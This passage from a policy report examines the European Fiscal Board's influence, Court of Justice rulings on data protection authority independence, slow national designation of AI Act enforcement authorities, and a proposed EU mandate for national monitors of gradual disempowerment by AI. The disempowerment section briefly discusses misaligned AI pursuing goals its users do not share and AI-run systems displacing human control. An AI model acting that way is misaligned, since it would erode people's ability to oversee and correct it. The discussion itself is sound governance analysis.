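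Hasekamp argued that each exception looks politically reasonable on its own, but a framework that makes a new one at every shock eventually loses its purpose. His example of leniency was Slovenia. Delo's *Se bo Slovenija jeseni ognila bruseljskemu postopku?* quotes him, in Slovenian, as saying that the Commission had not proposed a procedure against the country in June "although the conditions for it were technically met". The Commission had found Slovenia's 2025 spending non-compliant and saw a risk of a more serious breach in 2026.

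### The case for flexibility

The Commission had expected debt to rise at first. According to its *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Autumn Package*, 2025 and 2026 are the first two years of plans that have to put debt on a downward path only by the end of the adjustment period. A rise in debt during those years therefore does not show that the rules have failed.

Newsit's *Όχι από Κομισιόν στη δημοσιονομική χαλάρωση λόγω της ενεργειακής κρίσης* reports that the Commission had also refused a larger exception, the general escape clause. In March 2026 it told finance ministers that there was not enough evidence of a severe downturn to justify the clause. The Commission acknowledged that the defence clause would raise deficits and debt in many states, which was part of the Board's concern.

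The Commission argued that certain energy investments would make Europe's energy system more resilient and speed up the move away from fossil fuels. It proposed counting them within the existing leeway and wanted emergency help for households and firms to be targeted and temporary (Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*).

The finance ministers based their case mainly on the economic cycle. In July 2025 the Eurogroup thought a broadly neutral fiscal stance was appropriate for that year because the outlook had worsened and inflationary pressure had eased. Cutting deficits quickly can slow a weak economy further.

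Some of this is persuasive. Counting only new procedures understates enforcement, because at least nine states were already under one. In June 2026 the European Commission judged that all nine, including France, Italy and Poland, had taken effective action (*2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience*, 2026). The new energy support was also small. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility* puts it at 0.1% of EU GDP, compared with an IMF estimate of 2.2% in 2022. Hasekamp himself accepted that the Commission had tried not to be too rigid in the first year.

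The claim that energy investment fits within existing leeway is less convincing, because a country that planned to use only half of its defence allowance can now spend more in total than it otherwise could. Hasekamp pointed out that Estonia and Latvia, which had already used the full 1.5%, could even exceed it within certain limits. He also called the support for households and businesses "completely untargeted", so governments were not meeting the Commission's condition.

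The argument that debt will fall later depends on the plans being credible, and many national councils doubt that they are. In a summer 2026 survey by the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions (EU IFI Network), councils in nine of 27 countries thought it implausible that debt would be falling by the end of the adjustment period. Several showed that debt would still be rising even if the government kept strictly to its spending path. Their doubts are probably the best support for the Board's position, because these councils are independent of both the Board and the Commission.

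### What became of the Board's advice

| Advice | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simplify the fiscal rules (2018–19) | The 2024 rules use net expenditure as the main yearly target |
| Have a single escape clause (2018) | The EU has a general clause and national ones |
| Restrain budgets in 2026, apart from defence (June 2025) | The Eurogroup agreed in July, then endorsed a broadly neutral stance in December |
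| Plan how to pay for permanently higher defence spending (June 2025) | The Board repeated the advice in March 2026 |
| Explain compliance labels better (March 2026) | The Commission issued similar labels in November |
| Do not extend the defence clause to energy (June 2026) | The Board was still objecting to the extension in September |

The Board appears to have influenced the design of the rules more than decisions about current budgets. How much it influenced the design is unclear, because ministers and the Commission also wanted simpler rules. There are no studies of the Board like those of national councils, because the EU has only one such board and nothing to compare it with.

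The 2025 advice on the fiscal stance shows how limited the Board's short-term influence is. According to Agence Europe's *Eurogroup recommends fiscal restraint for 2026, excluding military spending*, ministers followed the Board's example in July. But their statement that month also accepted a broadly neutral stance once defence was included, so their December position was less of a reversal than it might appear. Ministers could support both the Board's principle and the Commission's forecast, so agreeing with the Board required them to give up little.

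Hasekamp said that governments' multi-year plans implied a tightening of 0.5% of GDP for 2027, while he saw a loosening of 0.2%. In an economy of €1,000 billion, that is a difference of €7 billion. The defence clause accounted for only a small part of the loosening.

The Commission's verdicts became harsher in November 2026. It found eight of 17 draft budgets compliant, four fewer than a year earlier, and judged Germany and Finland "at risk of non-compliance", according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). Both countries had passed in 2025. Bonini's *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole* (2026) reports that the Netherlands also received a negative opinion. Earlier that month, economy commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis had called compliance "imperative" for the credibility of the rules. The Board's criticism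 may have encouraged the change, but the budgets may simply have been worse.

This record does not fit a simple version of Tesche's theory. Neither the Board's budget nor the location of its secretariat stopped it from openly opposing a proposal the Commission had just made. However, the Commission could carry on without answering, because the 2015 decision had left out the duty to explain and the 2024 decision did not restore it. Tesche was also writing in 2021 about the older arrangement, and the Board may have become bolder since then because it gained new members, a second institution to advise and a legal guarantee that its advice would be public.

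### The network of national councils

National councils coordinate through the EU IFI Network rather than through the Board. The network has members in nearly every EU country and the United Kingdom. It helps councils exchange methods, publishes joint positions and compiles their assessments in the European Fiscal Monitor. In 2019 it announced that its secretariat would move to Brussels, where the think tank CEPS would host it.

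Some economists had suggested instead that the Board stand above the national councils, much as the European Central Bank stands above national central banks. The main argument for coordination is that several bodies may read the same rule differently. If a national council finds a serious deviation and the Board does not, a finance minister can quote whichever opinion is more convenient.

Many national councils were wary of this from the start. In 2015 their network warned that the Board must not jeopardise the enforcement of fiscal rules or the councils' own role in it. A CEPS workshop in early 2016, listed in the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' *Events*, discussed whether the Board and the councils were "Friends or foe?"

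National fiscal councils were reluctant to accept guidance from the European Fiscal Board for two main reasons. Many were only a few years old and were still trying to convince voters that they were independent national bodies. If they seemed to take instructions from Brussels, governments could dismiss them as agents of the Commission. They also doubted that the Board was independent, since it was attached to the Commission and Commission officials staffed its secretariat. Councils that had fought their own finance ministries for autonomy had little reason to take guidance from a body so close to another executive.

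The national councils' attitude softened when they saw that governments could cut their budgets or withhold information, and that outside support might help. In 2016 the network called for enforceable minimum standards on resources, access to information, the comply-or-explain rule and protection from political pressure. The Board discussed the subject in its 2019 annual report and later surveyed councils about the transposition of the 2024 directive. It had also issued a statement when Denmark planned to move its Economic Council away from the Copenhagen area, which the Board saw as a threat to the council's independence.

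The councils may have found it easier to cooperate with the Board and accept its public support because it has no power over them. Tesche nevertheless thought a European system of fiscal councils was unlikely. The Commission's economics department already had closer ties to the councils than the Board did, through a regularly updated database and two meetings a year.

The Board and the EU IFI Network now largely agree about the new rules. In the foreword to its summer 2026 monitor, the Network wrote that some councils no longer found national debt and deficit paths credible, even where governments formally complied with their spending paths. The Board had made much the same point about the Commission's labels in March.

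### The Board after ten years

The Board held a conference in Brussels in December 2026 to mark ten years since its first members were appointed. Lane took part in a panel on the next decade of the EU's fiscal framework. In his slides, he described the ECB as a "steadfast supporter" of the Board and the national councils but proposed no change to the Board's legal status. He also noted that the ECB had called in 2023 for independent bodies to have a stronger role in supervising budgets.

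According to Lane's slides, the Commission proposed in 2023 that national councils do more, including checking national budgets against EU rules and assessing whether debt was sustainable. The final legislation adopted only a limited part of this and left the councils' core role broadly unchanged. This complicates Tesche's account, because the Commission was not always the institution that wanted to keep independent scrutiny weak, at least scrutiny of governments.

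Some earlier plans for the Board were more ambitious. In 2015 and 2016, the ECB and the IMF suggested that it could eventually become a stand-alone institution. In 2016, Claeys, Darvas and Leandro proposed a European Fiscal Council made up of an executive board and the heads of the national councils. It would have had broad discretionary powers and been accountable to the European Parliament. Others wanted the Board to check whether national councils met agreed minimum standards.

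Tesche saw four possible futures for the Board: it could become a separate, independent institution, take a central role in coordinating national councils, stay as it was, or be abolished by the Commission. The outcome so far is closest to no change, although the Board's tasks now have a stronger legal basis.

Making the Board a separate institution would end its dependence on the Commission for staff and money, but governments would have to agree on its powers, and many of them have benefited from the exceptions it criticises. A duty to reply to the Board would be a smaller reform, which the five presidents proposed in 2015. If the Commission and the Council had to answer the Board within two months, as governments must now answer their national councils, they would have to give reasons for extending an escape clause or for not opening a procedure against a state such as Slovenia. A legal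 right to documents would let the Board check those reasons.

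## Two other EU mandates: data protection and AI Act authorities

EU law also requires member states to have data protection authorities, which supervise how companies and public bodies use personal data, and authorities to enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Unlike fiscal councils, both can give binding orders and impose fines. The data protection requirement dates from 1995, and the Court of Justice has enforced it against three states. Most governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities.

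### What complete independence means

A 1995 directive required each state to have at least one authority that monitored its data protection law "with complete independence". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the phrase and added detail. Members of an authority may not take instructions. They serve at least four years, and a state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The state must also give the authority the resources it needs, its own staff and a separate public budget.

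Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand information, enter premises, and order an organisation to change or stop what it does with personal data. The authority can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a welfare office used software to score claimants for fraud risk, the authority could order the office to stop feeding their data into it, while a fiscal council could at most publish an estimate of the software's cost.

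### Germany, Austria and Hungary in court

Germany lost the first case, C-518/07, in March 2010. The Commission had complained to the Court of Justice of the European Union that the German states (Länder) oversaw the authorities that supervised companies and other private bodies. Germany replied that this oversight only ensured that the authorities acted lawfully. The EDPS (2010), the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, reported that the Court rejected this argument. The Court held that an authority must be free from any direct or indirect outside influence and cannot be part of a government that may have an interest in the case. The Commission did not have to prove that a minister had interfered, because the risk of interference was enough.

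Germany also argued that in a democracy, officials with power over citizens should answer to an elected government. The Court replied that parliament can still appoint an authority's leaders and define its powers, and that courts can review its decisions. This is convincing for a body that applies a detailed law to individual cases, but would be less so for one that set taxes and spending, where the law leaves most choices open.

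Germany had to end the oversight but did not do so promptly. The Commission later sent Germany another formal notice and warned that it could ask the Court for a financial penalty.

Austria's case, C-614/10, concerned how its data protection commission was organised. Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities* lists three complaints: a Federal Chancellery official managed the commission, its office was part of the Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unrestricted right to information about its work. Austria argued that the German ruling did not require organisational independence. Under Austrian law, the commission's members already had to take no instructions. In October 2012 the Court held that this functional independence was essential but not sufficient.

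Austria therefore had to separate the commission's staff from the government's, end the chancellor's unconditional access, and ensure that whoever ran it held no government post. According to Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, the Court did not think an authority needed a separate budget to be independent. The GDPR has since added that requirement.

The Hungarian case, C-288/12, concerned András Jóri, whose term as data protection supervisor Hungary ended early when it created a new authority at the start of 2012. SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors* explains that the earlier law had allowed this only on narrow grounds such as long incapacity, a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary* (2014), a state may reorganise its authorities but must let a supervisor serve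 the full term, because a supervisor who fears early removal might start to comply with the government's wishes in advance.

The judgment came in April 2014, and Jóri's six-year term would have ended that September, so the ruling probably helped supervisors in other countries more than it helped him. Hungary had weakened its fiscal council in a similar way around 2010, but the Commission had no comparable law to invoke because the EU did not yet require member states to have fiscal councils.

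Some fiscal councils, such as the Dutch CPB, would probably fail the test the Court applied to Austria. EU fiscal law requires only functional autonomy, which is close to the standard the Court found insufficient for data protection.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates AI as a product. It bans some uses, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and makes companies label deepfakes. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other services.

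Under Article 70 of the AI Act, each state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market and takes complaints from anyone. It must also have at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that test certain systems before sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, market surveillance authorities can see a provider's documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties.

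Article 77 of the AI Act gives a role to national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen. When their work requires it, these bodies can demand documents that the Act makes companies keep. Governments had to list these bodies by November 2024. Several were late, according to MLex's *Several EU countries missed deadline to set up AI fundamental rights supervisors*, but by June 2026 all 27 had listed theirs. The lists range from one body in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Most of this was probably easy, since governments could list existing institutions.

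At EU level, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the bodies around it. The AI Board has one representative per state and only advises and coordinates. The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, and national authorities can also ask for the panel's help. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. An advisory forum includes companies, researchers and civil society.

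The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Many national authorities did not yet formally exist when the AI Office sent these requests.

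### Fifteen months after the deadline

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their Article 70 authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule and many had not put their choices into law, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations. Later counts use slightly different definitions but show slow progress.

| Date | Progress among the 27 states |
|---|---|
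| September 2025 | Seven had chosen a regulator |
| March 2026 | Eight were on the Commission's list of national contact points |
| June 2026 | Nine had designated both types of authority, 12 were part of the way and six had designated none |
| November 2026 | Six had chosen no authority and ten had only a provisional choice, which leaves 11 |

The September figure comes from ECO's *Portugal is not alone*. It overstates how many authorities were ready to work because it includes Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, which the Commission's list still marked as awaiting final adoption the next spring. The June count is by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The November figures are from Politico, as reported by the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, and the Commission confirmed the ten provisional decisions. The June and November sources conflict on Hungary, which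 is listed as fully designated in June but as having no authority in November.

A missing authority matters because parts of the Act already apply. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Six governments had no authority in November. Unless they set one up within three weeks, victims in those countries had no national AI authority to complain to, though they could go to court, or to the AI Office if the system was within its remit.

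The Commission criticised Estonia's delay in setting up AI supervision and asked for a quick solution. The responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, answered that the decisions could come early in the next parliament's term. She blamed the delay partly on the EU's changes to the law and said she would prefer central supervision at EU level (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). In November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the late states.

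Enforcement could be slow if the Commission treats AI authorities as it has treated deforestation authorities. Member states had to name authorities under the EU's deforestation law by 30 December 2023. The Commission opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland in November 2026, almost three years later (EUbusiness, *November 2026 EU infringements package*, 2026). A case begins with a letter that gives the government two months to reply, so a judgment would come much later.

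### What the omnibus law changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the digital omnibus. The law postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay gave governments that were running late more time before their authorities face the largest part of the work. It also weakened Article 77 for now, because companies don't yet have to produce much of the documentation that rights bodies could ask for.

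The omnibus also moved some supervision to Brussels. The AI Office now oversees AI systems whose provider (or another company in the same group) also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises a chatbot from a company that trains its own model, while the Spanish authority supervises a recruitment tool that a Spanish firm builds on another company's model. Several states had objected that centralisation would undermine national regulators (MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*), though Estonia's minister wanted more centralisation.

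It did not extend the deadline for naming authorities. Germany had suggested an extension, and Ireland wanted governments to consider either an extension or a pause before the Commission opened cases, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* still has the August 2025 date, and its only amended paragraph concerns advice to companies.

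### Comparison with the fiscal mandate

| | Fiscal councils | Data protection authorities | National AI authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No instructions, but the body can be part of another institution | "Complete independence", which the Court has enforced three times | "Independently, impartially and without bias" |
| Powers | Public opinions that a government must follow or answer | Orders, bans on using data, fines | Access to documents and source code, corrections, fines |
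| Minimum resources | "Adequate", no figure | What the authority needs, plus a separate budget, no figure | "Adequate", with a list of required skills, no figure |
| Speed | Slovenia's council had no members until more than three years after the deadline | First ruling on independence more than 11 years after the 1998 deadline | 16 of 27 states late after 15 months |

Article 70 is the weakest of the three on independence, though it comes with strong powers. It has no express ban on instructions, no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The Future of Life Institute's table lists Hungary's minister for enterprise development as its market surveillance authority, and a minister as Ireland's contact point until a new national AI office takes over. The GDPR would not allow a minister to be the data protection authority.

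The lower standard can reasonably be defended, because ministries and ordinary agencies have long checked the safety of toys and machines without being expected to be independent of the government. But governments are large users of AI, so they can have an interest in the outcome of supervision, which was the Court's concern about Germany. Article 74 of the AI Act deals with this for high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts by having a data protection authority or a body with equivalent safeguards supervise them. The requirement doesn't extend to welfare, so a minister could in principle supervise another minister's software for assessing claimants.

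Some states will have market surveillance authorities that are more independent than Article 70 requires, because they gave the role to their data protection authority. Denmark and Malta made theirs one of several market surveillance authorities, and Luxembourg proposed to make its data protection authority the main one.

The Court's rulings show that a short phrase in EU law can become a demanding standard if the Commission is willing to sue. The Commission had sued three times by April 2014, according to its memo *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities*, and each case took roughly two years in court. Legal action could also work for fiscal councils, at least on instructions and access to information.

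None of the three mandates sets a minimum number of staff. Article 70 is the most specific, requiring an AI authority to permanently have enough people who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, governments must report on their authorities' money and staff and assess whether these are adequate. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, wrote to governments asking for these reports. The Commission passes them to the AI Board, which can only make recommendations. MLex's *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* reports that limited capacity is already a problem for national enforcement.

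The AI Office has had trouble hiring too. It had more than 125 staff in September 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, but it was offering $55,000 to $120,000 for work that leading AI companies pay millions for (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about half the staff of Spain's fiscal council. An open letter from civil society groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what AI companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

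No fixed number would suit both Malta and Germany, but a formula could adjust for size. Spain already funds AIReF through a fee that grows with the budgets AIReF monitors. EU law could require something similar for any of these bodies, but governments would have to agree to pay more for their own supervision.

### Product checks and social change

An authority that checks whether an AI system complies with the law has a different job from one that monitors how AI affects a society over many years. Suppose a country has 100 welfare offices, each deciding 10,000 claims a year. In the first year, ten offices use AI to recommend decisions, and staff examine every recommendation properly. Five years later, 90 offices use it, and staff approve almost every recommendation. Software now in effect decides about 900,000 of the million claims a year, up from almost none.

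A market surveillance authority could inspect each office's software every year and always find that it met the technical requirements. A data protection authority could investigate whether an office had broken the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. Either might take action against a particular office, but neither would have to count how many decisions people still made across the country or tell parliament that the number was falling.

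No body under either mandate appears to have that second task, though several have a narrow part of it. Article 57 of the GDPR requires data protection authorities to monitor technological and commercial developments, but only as far as they affect personal data. The authorities also publish annual reports and send them to their national parliaments. In the AI Act, the "systemic risks" of the most capable models can include harm to democratic processes, as Marcelin notes. But the company behind each model must assess those risks, and a gradual change may come from thousands of ordinary systems that no single company controls.

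The AI Office probably comes closest. In November 2026, according to Uuk, it presented the advisory forum with a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The review would be useful background for anyone studying gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. But it covered the technology, so it would not show whether staff in those welfare offices still made decisions.

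Some of the information for such a record may soon exist. Market surveillance authorities already have to report to the Commission every year. From December 2027, certain users of high-risk AI systems, including some in welfare, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and send the result to the authority. An authority could combine these assessments to see where AI was taking over decisions. It would still know little about how often staff disagreed with the software, since users have to update an assessment only when relevant elements change.

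## Could an EU mandate create national monitors of AI-driven disempowerment?

The EU could require fiscal councils because excessive borrowing was a familiar problem with an agreed measure. Gradual disempowerment is a newer and much less settled idea. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power. This would happen because companies, governments and individuals kept choosing AI over people for one task after another. A version of the paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

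### How people keep institutions responsive

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence large institutions in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and they also have influence because institutions need them. A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that relies on human soldiers has to consider whether they will obey. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this second kind of influence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state or an economy that could do without people.

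In the United States, workers receive around 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so companies mostly produce what people want and can pay for. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer fund that demand and a strike would no longer stop production. A company that checked every AI decision would be slower than its competitors. People might still live comfortably on investments or state payments while deciding less and less, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the extreme version, called absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

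Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss content weaken that safeguard.

The paper compares the effect of AI on the state to that of oil or similar income in rentier states, which depend less on their taxpayers. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Automated security forces might never refuse an order, and politicians who rely on AI to draft and interpret laws might keep only formal control over decisions.

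A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then rely for money on a state that no longer depends on their work.

The argument is mostly theoretical and relies heavily on the comparison with rentier states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may well survive a change in revenue sources. Most EU states are more like Norway than like the usual examples of rentier states.

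### What critics dispute

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that its author calls very rough, argues in detail against the hypothesis. The author expects that even if wages disappear, people will still own the companies and machines and so receive the income. A few rich people would then probably hold most of the power, and AI systems would hold little of their own. Leaders of states and AI companies would lose power too only if the AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its users did not share. The author guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

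Two other points in the post matter for any monitor. Handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If the change is gradual, people can understand it better and respond once it begins.

Ownership may protect people less than the post assumes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But much of this dispute doesn't matter for a national monitor, because a nurse whose vote and work no longer count has lost her influence whether it went to software or to a few shareholders.

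Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out opposition. Its feedback loops only make things worse, while in real societies people organise, protest and change their minds about a technology. He expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power steadily. But people need to know what is happening before they can oppose it, so a monitor could help create some of the resistance he finds missing.

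In *Gradual disempowerment*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are, but thinks the problem could be important enough to deserve more research. That seems about right. Given this uncertainty, a monitor would have to be useful to people who doubt the hypothesis.

### Related proposals

Searches found no published proposal for the EU or any other supranational body to require national monitors of disempowerment. The model mandate below is therefore original and draws mainly on the fiscal, data protection and AI mandates.

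The closest proposals cover parts of this idea. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that governments and other organisations track over time how much human participation remains in important decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies and others name the person responsible for each consequential decision, and later give an outside supervisor the power to stop it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, American proposals instead start from FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, and would have AI models tested before release.

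### Legal basis and the cross-border reason

The EU can act only where its treaties give it the power to. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that keep the single market working. A duty to examine how a national welfare office reaches its decisions would be hard to fit under that article. Article 352 lets the EU pursue its objectives where no specific power exists, but only if every government agrees. Article 338 covers statistics that the EU needs for its work, so it might support common indicators, though probably not an independent body with a right to a reply. Governments could also sign a separate treaty, as they did for the Fiscal Compact, but enforcement would be weaker.

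ESCWA's *Independent Monitoring Frameworks* explains that Article 33(2) of the UN disability convention already requires states to have a framework with at least one independent mechanism to monitor the convention. This duty exists even though no single number measures whether a country respects disabled people's rights, so the lack of such a number does not by itself rule out a monitoring duty.

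The cross-border argument is weaker for AI than for fiscal policy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries limit AI to protect human influence and others don't, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least say. This supports common limits on AI. It supports common monitoring only indirectly, in that governments are unlikely to agree on limits without comparable evidence. An EU mandate also would not apply to some of the strongest competitors, which are outside the EU.

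### Choosing what to measure

Moon and Boudreaux acknowledge that no widely accepted metric exists. They propose tracking the distribution, minimum size and membership of decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree.

On an appeals panel of three officials that decides by majority, any two can settle a case, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. If an AI system takes over one official's vote, the smallest coalition still has two members, but two of the three pairs now include the AI. If the AI's view alone settled every case, the panel would have reached what the report calls the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so a monitor would have to record who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

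*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead scores human agency from 0 to 1. It accepts that any score involves value judgements. It does not specify how influence is distributed, so a country might score 0.7 because everyone had lost a little influence or because a third of the population had lost nearly all of it.

A new monitor would need figures it could collect in its first year or two. The table lists candidates, including several that Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

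| Indicator | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | How much of the economy's output goes to workers | Who makes decisions; causes other than AI |
| Public decisions taken without human review | How far public bodies have handed over individual cases | Whether reviewers really check; who set the rules |
| Popular content made mainly by people | Human part in producing culture | Whether AI chooses what audiences see |
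| Complexity of legislation | Whether citizens can follow the law | Laws were hard to read long before AI |
| Members of decisive coalitions | Whether people can still settle a decision | Informal influence, where nobody votes |

Labour's share of income is the easiest measure to obtain. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a fall in it the "surefire marker" that companies are adopting AI agents. The reasoning comes from a standard model in which the share stays constant because, when machines become 10% cheaper, companies use about 11% more of them and so spend the same amount. If AI can replace workers so easily that companies respond to the same price drop by using 30% more machines, spending on them rises by 17% and workers' share falls.

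The American figure did fall. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that workers' share of US output dropped from 55.3% to 54.1% in a year, the lowest since records began after the Second World War. In an economy of €1,000 billion, that would move €12 billion a year from workers to owners. But Scheid attributes the fall to AI only in part, and inflation was also high. (The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give comes from a different data series, so the two figures do not show a fall of six points.)

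So "surefire" is too strong. The share also moves with energy prices, the mix of industries and the profits that multinationals book in a country, which make Ireland's GDP figures notoriously hard to interpret. Above all, it measures income rather than control. People could keep their wages while software made the decisions, or lose their wages and still fully control parliament.

Public decisions made without human review are closer to the hypothesis, but governments rarely count them. Public inventories of AI usually list systems, and one system might handle a dozen decisions a year while another handles a million. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that Maryland lists 75 use cases and Connecticut 31 systems.

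Even a good count of automated decisions would treat them all alike. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues more generally that figures on AI use don't separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. It suggests testing for "rubber-stamping" by sending human reviewers cases they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. A commenter adds that such tests catch the failures a tester expects, but miss reviewers who spot an error and don't dare to report it.

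Human presence can also be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistant shapes the values in a team's work, a count of humans would not reflect its influence.

Public decisions are probably the best subject for a first mandate, because governments already hold most of the records and ministers can change the result. Monitors could also report labour's share of income as background, without a threshold.

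### Tasks, data and the government's reply

A national monitor would have four tasks:

- publish a yearly reading for each indicator, with its margin of error;
- test whether human reviewers in public bodies catch mistakes;
- give an opinion on any bill or large contract that would hand a new class of decisions to AI;
- announce when a reading crosses a threshold, and check afterwards whether the correction works.

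The founding law would need to give a national monitor the right to logs, contracts and staffing figures from every public body, and the power to set deadlines, as Poland's fiscal council has. The law should also list the data, so that a ministry can't narrow the list later, as Spain's did.

The Parliament Magazine's *EU Pact on Migration & Asylum* argued that the national monitors planned for border screening should be able to make unannounced visits and interview people. A monitor of automated decisions should have the same powers inside public offices, because documents alone would not show how a busy office works.

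Data from companies would be harder to get. Large employers could tell the national statistics office how they use AI in hiring, pay and dismissal, and the office would pass combined figures to the monitor. The monitor could ask the authority that enforces the AI Act, where one exists, for documents about a particular AI system. This would protect trade secrets but give the monitor a much less detailed picture of companies than of the state.

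The government would have to follow each opinion or explain publicly within two months why it had not. If the opinion concerned a bill, parliament could not hold the final vote until the government had replied, which would close a gap in the 2024 fiscal directive. Companies would not have to reply, because a software supplier doesn't need votes and so has less to fear from a critical opinion.

### Safeguards, staff and a central board

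Members would serve a single fixed term, take no instructions, and be barred from working in government or for AI companies for three years afterwards. If parliament left a seat empty for six months, the president of the supreme court could name a temporary member, to prevent a long vacancy like Slovenia's. However, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, finds that a dominant government can often get its preferred candidates appointed despite safeguards against partisanship. It adds that foreign members can make a body more credible but may weaken its legitimacy at home.

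The mandate should also contain the number that EU fiscal law avoids. One possible minimum is eight specialist staff, plus one for every five million inhabitants. That would give Malta eight and Germany about 25. Across the EU it comes to roughly

$$27 \times 8 + \frac{450}{5} = 306$$

people. At about €140,000 per post, which is what the median budget and staff of fiscal councils imply, the total would be around €43 million a year. Finding the people might be harder than finding the money, given the AI Office's trouble with hiring.

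A small central board would set common definitions, check the national monitors' methods and publish comparisons. Unlike the European Fiscal Board, it would have a right to a reply from the Commission.

### A reading, a threshold and a reply

Suppose a country's welfare offices decide a million claims a year. Software decides 100,000 of them with no human involved. For another 500,000, it recommends a decision, which an official approves or rejects. Officials decide the remaining 400,000 themselves.

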